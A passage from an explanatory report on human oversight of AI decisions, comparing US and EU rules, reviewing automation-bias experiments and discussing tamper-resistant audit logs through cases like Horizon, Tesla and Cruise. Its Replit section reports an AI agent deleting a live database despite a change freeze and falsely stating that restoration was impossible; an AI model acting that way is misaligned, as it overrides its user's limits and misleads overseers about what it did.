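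According to Crenshaw, the department promised in its cover letter to the October draft to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw wanted a delay of at least twelve months instead, because a policy statement does not bind anyone later. This concern has some force, since Weiser's last term ends in January 2027 and a successor will decide whether to keep the promise.

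A lawsuit may delay enforcement further. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser in federal court to block the 2024 act as unconstitutional. Two weeks later the US Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that the act violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. On 27 April a magistrate judge protected companies from investigation and penalties for any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). xAI agreed to request the injunction once Weiser had completed the rulemaking, according to the law firm Jenner & Block.

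The pause may not cover the new act, although Staney treats it as doing so. The judge's order concerned the 2024 act and came before the legislature replaced it, and Jenner & Block describes a promise not to enforce that act against xAI in particular. The legislature has also removed the duties of care that seem to have provoked the equal-protection claim, so xAI may need different arguments against the new act. A Denver employer would take a risk by treating the pause as an extension of its own deadline.

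The case is part of a wider federal effort against state AI laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, and in March 2026 the administration published a National AI Legislative Framework. Only a court ruling or an act of Congress could override a state law, and Congress has been reluctant before. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In late November 2026, Colorado's act and California's rules were both still due to apply from 1 January 2027.

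### California: human involvement as a way out

Whether the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) apply depends on human involvement. Under section 7001, a reviewer must understand the system's output and also analyse other relevant information, so a recruiter who understands the scores but never opens an application is not sufficiently involved.

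Unless a business meets the test, it has three sets of duties. First, before using the technology, it must give notice of how the technology works, what part humans play and how the business would decide about someone who opts out. Second, it must explain a decision on request, including the output and how it used that output. According to National Law Review, it has 10 business days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to answer it, with a possible extension of another 45. Third, it must give people at least two ways to opt out of the technology, or offer them an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

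According to Zweifel-Keegan, the opt-out and appeal duties do not apply to hiring if a business uses the technology solely to assess someone's ability to perform in a job, and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A Sacramento employer with a well-tested ranking system could let it reject applicants by itself, and those applicants would have no right under these rules to reach a human. They would still be entitled to the notice and the explanation.

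The rules apply to a business that has annual revenue above roughly $28 million, has personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns more than half of its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's act has no size threshold and also covers nonprofits.

California's approach gives employers a good reason to put a competent person in charge of each decision. Its weakness is that the employer initially decides whether its own recruiters are sufficiently involved. If it wrongly decides that they are, applicants receive no notice, so they are unlikely to discover the mistake.

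### Federal agencies' own systems

Federal agencies follow their own policy, memorandum M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies for the president, issued it in April 2025 to replace a Biden-era version. The memorandum sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to implement them and must stop using high-impact systems that do not comply.

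Before deployment, an agency must test the system and assess its likely impact. Afterwards, it must monitor performance and make sure the system's operators are adequately trained. It must also provide human oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable, and give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate.

These qualifiers give agencies considerable discretion. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice in writing if following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The "principal basis" test is narrower than Colorado's. If a federal office in Denver used an applicant's score as one modest factor among several, the system might not be high-impact, while a private employer in the city that did the same would have to rebut a presumption.

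### Clinicians and denials of care

Health insurance has some of the strictest oversight duties in US law. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health plans and insurers from using AI to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that question. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The ban does not obviously stop health plans and insurers from using AI to approve routine requests.

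Federal rules are similar for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to standard Medicare. Before a plan refuses all or part of a request as medically unnecessary, a physician or other suitable health professional with relevant expertise must review it. In guidance from February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare allowed plans to use algorithms as an aid, but required them to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. For example, if an algorithm predicts that similar patients need fourteen days in a nursing facility, the plan cannot end a patient's stay on day fourteen for that reason alone.

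Patients get this review without asking for it, which matters because someone who is seriously ill may never file an appeal. But neither rule sets a minimum time for the review, so a clinician who signs off on denials in batches might appear to comply. A regulator would need records of what the clinician read to show otherwise.

### Human judgment over the use of force

The US Department of Defense has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, whereas the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. The January 2023 version of the US policy, Directive 3000.09, requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every strike, although people often read it that way. The appropriate level can vary by weapon. For example, a system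 that shoots down incoming missiles may leave its operator no time to approve each shot, so people exercise judgment mostly by deciding where and when to switch it on.

Some of the design duties resemble those in Article 14. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for activating and deactivating it. The weapon must also operate within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

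Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt, including certain operator-supervised weapons that protect bases and crewed vehicles from sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

### The duties compared

Only some of these rules let the affected person influence whether a human reviews the case. The table compares them with Article 14, which gives the overseer abilities but does not entitle the applicant to demand their use.

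| Rule | When a human acts | Who can demand it | What the human must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | While the system is in use | Regulators, through the provider's design duty | Monitor and interpret the system, override or reverse its output, and stop it |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | After an adverse outcome | The affected person, to the extent commercially reasonable | Weigh primary evidence and change the decision |
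| California ADMT rules, human involvement | Before the decision | Nobody; the business chooses it to stay outside the rules | Interpret the output, analyse other relevant information, and make or change the decision |
| California ADMT rules, human appeal | After the decision | The affected person, if the business offers an appeal in place of an opt-out | Overturn the decision |
| OMB M-25-21 | During use and on appeal | OMB, and the affected person where appropriate | Intervene in the system's use and review its effects on the person |
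| California SB 1120 and Medicare Advantage rules | Before an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary | Nobody needs to; the review is automatic | Judge medical necessity from the patient's own circumstances |
| Defense Directive 3000.09 (2023) | From design to use | Senior defence officials | Exercise appropriate judgment over force, and activate or deactivate the weapon |

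## Does human oversight catch the errors it is meant to catch?

Human reviewers catch some of an AI system's errors, but in most experiments they accept many wrong recommendations and sometimes overturn good ones. Training and warnings seem to help less than EU lawmakers assumed in Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. But results vary considerably with the task, and an employer can measure how well its own reviewers perform.

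### Recruiters and biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each of 1,526 scenarios, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and pick three candidates to interview. The researchers chose CVs of similar quality and used names and club memberships to signal race. Each participant worked once without AI, once with neutral recommendations and twice with simulated recommendations that favoured one racial group.

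Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The most biased version recommended only one group, so participants corrected roughly a tenth of the bias. Those who took a test of unconscious associations before screening were up to 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job.

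This experiment probably somewhat overstates how readily people follow AI. The CVs were about equally good, so nothing in them contradicted the AI, and participants who followed it did not pass over a better candidate. A recruiter who sees an excellent application with a score of 38 has more reason to object.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 for a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had already done a task, such as adding up numbers against the clock, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done it well.

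About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the group using the "generic" AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Those who decided alone favoured women over men. The fair AI removed that preference, but users of the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The warning did not prevent this. Financial incentives may explain part of the result, because most participants would have earned the most by following their assigned system, and nobody paid them to be fair. A recruiter with hiring targets may face similar incentives.

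But even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a computer's advice, rather than automation bias. Some overrode the fair AI to pick people who matched their own preferences, so an override can introduce discrimination as well as remove it. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

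### Doctors and wrong advice

Medical experiments are useful because there is usually a correct answer to compare with the doctor's. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a well-known study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so expertise reduced the effect but did not remove it. However, a system that is wrong in 30% of cases after a perfect start is unusual, and these figures don't predict error rates in a real clinic.

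Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) did much better. In 560 assessments with AI support, they estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%. They changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times. In 29 of those cases they corrected a mistake, and in 38 they abandoned a correct answer, an automation bias rate of about 7%. This rate probably understates the danger, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger.

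Article 26 requires training, but training did not fully protect doctors from AI errors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult ChatGPT, running the GPT-4o model, on six fictional cases. About 70% did so. One group received error-free advice, and the other received advice containing clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted. The second group's diagnostic scores were significantly lower, although using the advice was optional. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

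These experiments concentrate on bad advice, but good advice helps doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. However, doctors and AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone. That is a good result for a hospital deciding whether to buy the system, but less encouraging for a legislator who wants the doctor to catch its errors.

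### When a reviewer makes a good system worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the most cited overview of the field, reached a similar result by combining 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences between groups as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations (0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium). People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23).

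Much depended on who was better at the task to begin with. When people alone outperformed the AI alone, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
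| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying photos of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

They suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong about it. This is a problem for oversight, since organisations tend to automate tasks that computers do better than people. In a 1983 paper on industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that operators have to check a machine that the company installed because it outperforms them. As AI systems improve, more tasks will be like the hotel reviews, where the AI outperforms the person checking it.

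However, the averages cover older systems and mostly measure accuracy, whereas a legislator may care more about rare, serious errors. For example, a reviewer might wrongly change ten borderline rankings but stop one system failure that would have rejected every applicant with a foreign degree. That reviewer could be worth employing even if average accuracy fell.

Experimental design may also make people look worse. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions that told participants whether their answers were right. Human–AI combinations did slightly better than the stronger of the two alone when participants got this feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly worse when they didn't (g = −0.17), though neither figure clearly differs from zero. Explanations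 of the AI's reasoning were associated with clearly worse results without feedback (g = −0.31). With feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.3) but uncertain. No study randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain the gap.

Recruiters get very little feedback of this kind. If a high score leads the Dublin recruiter to interview a poor candidate, the recruiter will find out in the interview, but nobody will ever find out if a low score leads the recruiter to reject an excellent one. With so little feedback, the on-screen explanations that vendors may add to meet Article 14 could even increase misplaced trust in the scores.

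Feedback may not be enough either. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article also gives an example of successful oversight, in which child welfare workers corrected an algorithm's wrong advice.

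### The case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, used findings like these to argue against laws that require human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people cannot reliably do what they require, such as spotting a bad prediction or correcting for bias. Green also argued that governments can use these policies to justify systems they would otherwise have to fix or abandon, because the policies treat a human reviewer as a safeguard. On this view, an ineffective reviewer is worse than none because the public and the courts believe that somebody is checking the system.

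For example, Poland's employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of help. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, describes the scheme in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Staff had the formal power to change a classification, but they had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

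In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that when an automated system fails, its human operator often takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She called the operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. The driver was at fault and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But US accident investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive during a task that consists mostly of waiting. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company.

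Similarly, if an employer in Dublin requires a recruiter to confirm four hundred rejections in an afternoon and a tribunal later finds discrimination, the log will show the recruiter's name against every rejection. The EDPS recommends that organisations ask, after such failures, why the workload and the warnings made the error likely, as well as why the person missed it.

### Three replies

Defenders of oversight can answer that bad results reflect bad design. A reviewer who records a judgment before seeing the score, has time to read the file and knows that nobody will punish an override may perform far better than the average participant in an experiment. According to the EDPS, oversight needs at least four things to work: a means of intervening, enough information, real authority and the right intentions. The economic research institute ZEW (2023) concludes that regulators should have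 human oversight tested, and that nobody should rely on it where the tests show that it fails to prevent harm. This reply is persuasive, but it supports only oversight that has been tested, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires the Dublin employer to test its recruiters.

There are also reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, treats fairness partly as a matter of accountability and empathy. An applicant who took four years off to care for a parent can explain this to a recruiter, who can decide that the gap should not count and later answer for that decision. A ranking system can disregard the gap only if someone anticipated the case. The argument is stronger for a review that the applicant can take part in, like the one in Colorado, than for a recruiter who confirms rejections without contacting anyone.

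Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, a government agency should have to show that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight, and that the public should be able to review the agency's case. The EDPS summarises a related proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux, under which organisations would justify each system in a detailed report, publish the results of tests of their overseers, rotate the people in supervisory roles and answer in court for failures. Laux calls this "institutionalised distrust" because it is designed on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be careless or biased.

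In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns EU institutions that a system that needs frequent human correction to avoid harm has design faults and should not go into use until they are fixed. Following this advice would stop an organisation from using its reviewers as a substitute for a working product. The checklist is voluntary, however, and is not aimed at private employers.

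### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per case

The best-known example of nominal review comes from US health insurance. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system used by Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers. The system checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which Cigna would cover the test or procedure. If it was not, the claim went to a Cigna doctor, who could sign off denials in batches without opening the patient's file.

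Company records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took ten seconds to submit fifty denials. Cigna had also predicted that only about 5% of patients would appeal denials of one test it planned to add to the system.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, that sped up payment for routine procedures by automatically approving claims with the correct codes. It also said the review took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. Some of this is fair. Matching codes is a mechanical task, and many of the denials may have been correct under the patients' plans. But a patient who receives an unexpected bill has still suffered a loss, and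 whether a doctor reviewed the claim doesn't depend on whether the software counts as AI.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge let part of the case proceed, including the argument that Cigna had broken the terms of its own plans, under which a medical director was supposed to decide whether care was medically necessary. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so the ruling did not settle how Cigna's doctors worked or whether any particular denial was wrong.

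Cigna's doctors had the licences, training and formal authority that an oversight law would normally require, but according to ProPublica, they were not expected to look at the case under Cigna's process.

### How to measure oversight

The most direct method is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer finds. The Spanish agency AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode that makes the system produce some wrong outputs. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it to train staff and to test them before launch, with cases like those they will see in real work. AESIA would restrict the mode to test environments, because a planted error in live use could lead to a real one. Airport security tests screeners during live work. Software inserts images of fictional weapons into the X-rays they are checking, at unpredictable intervals, and immediately shows them whether they caught the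 threat.

Suppose the Dublin employer mixes 40 strong but fictional applications, each given a falsely low score, into a test batch of 400, and the recruiter overrides 26 of those scores. The detection rate is 65%, though with so few cases the recruiter's true rate could be from about 50% to 78%. The employer also needs to count how many correct scores the recruiter changed, because someone who overrides every score will catch every planted error.

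Reviewers who do well in a test with planted errors may still miss errors in real use. People pay more attention when they know they are being tested, and attention tends to fall when errors are rare, as they should be outside the test. The test also covers only errors that somebody thought to plant. Reviewers may not notice that a system gives women slightly lower scores across thousands of applications, because no individual ranking may look wrong.

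Override rates are much easier to collect but much harder to interpret. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The system might be good, the officers might not question it, or both. If a ranking system makes 40 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, a careful recruiter who corrects those 40 has an override rate of 4%. A careless recruiter who changes 40 decisions at random has the same rate, but would typically correct only one or two mistakes and introduce about 38 new ones. A high rate is no easier to interpret, since it can reflect a poor system or, as in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the reviewer's own prejudices.

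The rate is more informative if the recruiter records a decision before seeing the score. The employer can then see how often the recruiter changed that decision after seeing the score, and a second recruiter, working separately, can judge whether the changes were improvements. This takes extra time, so an employer would probably do it only for a sample of decisions.

Time per case is most useful for identifying reviews that were too short to be real. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so Cigna's figure is strong evidence that its doctors did not read the files, although it does not show that the denials were wrong. A long time is much weaker evidence that a review took place, because a recruiter may have left the application open while doing something else. Averages can also mislead. A recruiter who spends ten minutes on each of 20 applications and two seconds on each of the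 other 380 averages about 32 seconds, which describes neither group, so an auditor should ask for the full distribution of times.

Appeal outcomes come closest to showing whether decisions were right, but they cover only the people who appealed. If an insurer denies 1,000 claims, 50 patients appeal and 30 of them win, the reversal rate is 60%. That rate can't be applied to the other 950 denials, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. A low number of reversals doesn't necessarily mean the denials were right either, since people may not have known they could appeal or may have been too ill to do so.

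The remedy is to re-examine a random sample of decisions that nobody challenged. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example sampling rate and includes both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. Checking both would let the Dublin employer find good applicants whose applications the recruiter never read, as well as weak ones who got an interview. The employer should also compare results by sex, age and ethnicity, where the law allows, to reveal small, consistent biases. Like any later review, sampling depends on good records, and the organisation that keeps them is usually the one that the figures might embarrass.

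## Why might an audit log need to resist tampering?

An audit log needs protection mainly because it could often incriminate the organisation that keeps it. The Dublin employer holds the records of which applications its recruiter opened and for how long. If applicant 2217 brings a discrimination claim, those records may be the best evidence for either side, and the employer's staff can reach them first. The employer has a motive to change them if they show that nobody opened the application. Even if they show a careful ten-minute review, the applicant has little reason to believe records that the employer could have edited, so an honest employer would struggle to use them in its defence.

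### Who might change a record

An administrator has the easiest access to the log and might change an entry to hide a mistake or do a manager a favour. A support engineer with no bad motive might correct a wrong figure directly in the database because the proper procedure takes a day, leaving no trace of the change.

A company has its strongest motive to tamper with a log after an accident or once a lawsuit begins, but it can also lose evidence by doing nothing. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) describes a case between two self-driving car companies in which AllRide failed to switch off an automatic deletion setting on its email server. The setting destroyed emails across the company from before mid-March 2019. The judge entered default against AllRide, so it lost without a trial.

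Intruders often erase the traces of a break-in to delay its discovery. Someone who steals applicants' data from the Dublin office may delete the entries that show the login and the download. If the intruder has taken over an administrator's account, a log that administrators can edit won't prevent this.

Moving a log to a new database can accidentally drop, duplicate or reorder entries. In the litigation over Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, an expert asked about an aborted copy between two database versions, after which 247 branches reported discrepancies in cash or stock. The Post Office's solicitors replied that they did not understand the question's relevance, according to the 2019 judgment in *Bates v Post Office*, so the exchange did little to establish what caused the discrepancies.

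An AI system with write access to its own logs can alter or delete them, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. For example, if an engineer gives an agent too much access and a broad instruction to free up disk space, the agent might delete its logs along with other files.

### Four properties of a reliable record

People who ask whether they can trust a log may be asking about any of four properties, and a log can have one without the others.

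| Property | What it means | How the Dublin log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the entry since the system wrote it | A manager changes a score of 38 to 58 after a complaint |
| Completeness | Nothing relevant is missing | The log lists every rejection but omits which applications the recruiter opened |
| Truth | The entry was correct when the system wrote it | The recruiter records a four-second glance as a full review |
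| Availability | The keeper can produce the record when someone is entitled to it | The log is intact, but nobody at the company can find it |

Tamper resistance only protects log entries from being changed after they are recorded. It may even make a false entry more persuasive, because the log's keeper can truthfully say that nobody has altered it.

Tamper resistance helps keep a log complete under two conditions. It can prevent or expose the removal of an entry, but it cannot reveal an event that was never logged. The software must therefore record each event automatically as it happens, without leaving the recruiter to decide whether it is worth recording. Someone outside the employer's control also needs to know how far the log extended on a given date. Otherwise, an administrator could delete the last week of entries, or build a shorter log from scratch, and the result would look consistent.

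Availability depends mostly on indexing, on staff who know where to look and on someone with the power to demand the record.

### Horizon: false shortfalls and remote changes

The Post Office began installing the Horizon system in its branches in about September 1999. When the system showed a shortfall in a branch, the subpostmaster who ran the branch had to pay the difference. The Post Office also prosecuted people for the missing money, and about 1,000 of these cases between 1999 and 2015 were wrongful, according to STV News' *Post Office Inquiry*.

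In *Hamilton v Post Office Ltd*, Lord Justice Holroyde (2021) considered the appeals of 42 people who had been convicted after the Post Office prosecuted them. The Post Office had a severe conflict of interest because it was both the supposed victim and the prosecutor, and its case relied on accounts from its own system, Horizon. Fujitsu, the contractor that supported Horizon, also had a reputation to protect. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees had known before the launch that Horizon could produce losses that were "illusory rather than real".

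Fujitsu could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had accepted before the trial. According to a summary of the 2019 judgment for the Post Office's board, Fujitsu had wide abilities to make these changes, under "inadequate" controls. The copy of the judgment held by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026) shows that the judge found a whole team of Fujitsu support staff had far wider access than they should have had, even though the Post Office's expert had named access control and audit among Horizon's main protections.

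A tamper-resistant log of those remote changes would have let a defendant check whether anyone at Fujitsu had altered the account before the alleged theft, using a record that neither company could revise. It could also have cleared Fujitsu's engineers where they had changed nothing. The defendant would still have had to know that remote changes were possible, and a court would have had to order disclosure of the log.

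A tamper-resistant log would not have corrected the Horizon software's errors, because it would have preserved every false entry exactly as Horizon created it. One fault, known as the Dalmellington bug, took five years to find because its effects looked like a user's mistake. It put one branch's accounts out by about £25,000. The Post Office later corrected 114 of the bug's effects on branch accounts. Its barrister still suggested at the trial that they were human error, but the judge rejected this. Somebody had to compare the accounts with evidence from outside the system, such as the cash in the branch, to expose the fault.

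No form of storage can protect data that was never collected, and other useful evidence was missing for this reason. The Post Office issued "transaction corrections" when its records disagreed with those of a client such as a bank, but its witnesses said that it did not keep data on how many complaints about these corrections it upheld. The judge considered those figures necessary for assessing the process. From a figure for one bank, Santander, the judge calculated that roughly one in four disputed corrections should not have been issued.

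### Tesla: the second copy in the car

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, when he looked away from the road to find a dropped phone. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

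The later dispute over evidence concerned a "snapshot", a package of data that the car's computer compiles after a crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers almost immediately. Tesla's system confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard in Teslas.

The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla found some video and diagnostic data, but no snapshot. It had searched by two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip, and concluded from the lack of results that the car had never sent the snapshot. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them since the crash. That October, a hacker working for them recovered the snapshot from a copy of the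 memory, along with proof that Tesla had received it.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy the data. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom found Tesla negligent but said the evidence did not show wilful withholding or deliberate destruction. She refused to decide the case against Tesla on this ground but ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' related costs.

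What happened on the server remained unclear at the trial that July. Bolado (2025) reports that a Tesla software engineer could not explain how the data was deleted or moved. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, testimony from the Autopilot team indicated that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the server copy. But Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that there had been no cover-up and that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed the data was neither deleted nor corrupted.

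A tamper-evident log of administrators' actions could have narrowed this disagreement by showing whether anyone deleted or moved the snapshot, when, and from which account. If Tesla mislaid the data, as it maintains, the log would have helped Tesla too. The jury held the company 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that the accusations about the data had prejudiced the jury.

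Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Electrek reports that on 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which filed in support of Tesla, lists the appeal as pending on its page *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

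Even a tamper-resistant log is no use to a claimant who cannot get it, and it would not have made Tesla search its servers more thoroughly. In a separate Florida case, a judge ruled in October 2025 that Tesla had wilfully disregarded orders to hand over test records. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that the company had produced them in July 2025, nearly two years after the first order, as part of 123,000 pages of test material.

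The recovered snapshot did not settle who was to blame for the crash. In a video made from it, the car detects a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending.

### Cruise: an accurate video and an incomplete report

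On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its detection system did not register that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise's employees left the dragging out of their spoken summary in a video call the next morning. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also omitted the dragging, although the form specifically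 asked for post-crash details.

Cruise gave NHTSA the video the same day but did not correct the written report. It left out the dragging again in another report ten days after the crash. Cruise later admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors can revive the charge if the company breaks the terms of the deal. The state also revoked Cruise's permit, and the company temporarily stopped all operations, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

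A tamper-resistant log would probably have made no difference in the Cruise case. Cruise controlled the video, and the version it handed over still showed the dragging. The problem was the written summary. A regulator could guard against a repeat by requiring the original recording with every report and having someone compare the two.

The crash also shows how an automatic log can be wrong without anyone lying. The car had not detected the woman underneath it, so its software might have logged the movement at that moment as an ordinary move to the roadside. An investigator could find the mistake by watching the camera video, which did not depend on the software's interpretation.

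### Replit: an agent's account of its own actions

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. The agent deleted a live database even though Lemkin had imposed a freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin also accused the agent of faking data, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

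When Lemkin asked about restoring the database, the agent replied that this was impossible because it had destroyed every version. Posts reproduced by LatestLY show that Lemkin then found that the restore function worked. Replit confirmed that the data had been restored from a backup, according to SFist (2025).

A language model generates an explanation of its actions after the event, and the explanation may not match what the software did. The agent's wrong answer about the backup is an example. Many people still read its replies as a confession, because they included phrases such as "a catastrophic failure on my part". The commands that the server received and the list of existing backups would be better evidence, and Replit could record both without relying on the agent.

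A tamper-resistant log of those commands would have given Lemkin a reliable account of the deletion, but would not have prevented it. An ordinary log that the agent had no permission to edit would also have given him a reliable account. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating the databases that developers experiment on from the live ones. This access control and the backup dealt with most of the harm.

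### When access controls and backups are enough

Measures like Replit's may well be enough for a low-stakes system. If the Dublin employer uses software to suggest interview times, a wrong entry in the log might mean that someone has to make a phone call. The employer can restrict who may edit the log and back it up every night. More elaborate protection would require extra storage and staff time to check it, and would add more ways for the system to fail, with very little benefit to applicants.

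Detailed logging also puts workers under surveillance. A log that shows when a recruiter opened an application and how far they scrolled can prove that they read it, but it is also a minute-by-minute record of their day. A manager could use it to rank recruiters by speed, which would discourage the careful reading the log was meant to prove.

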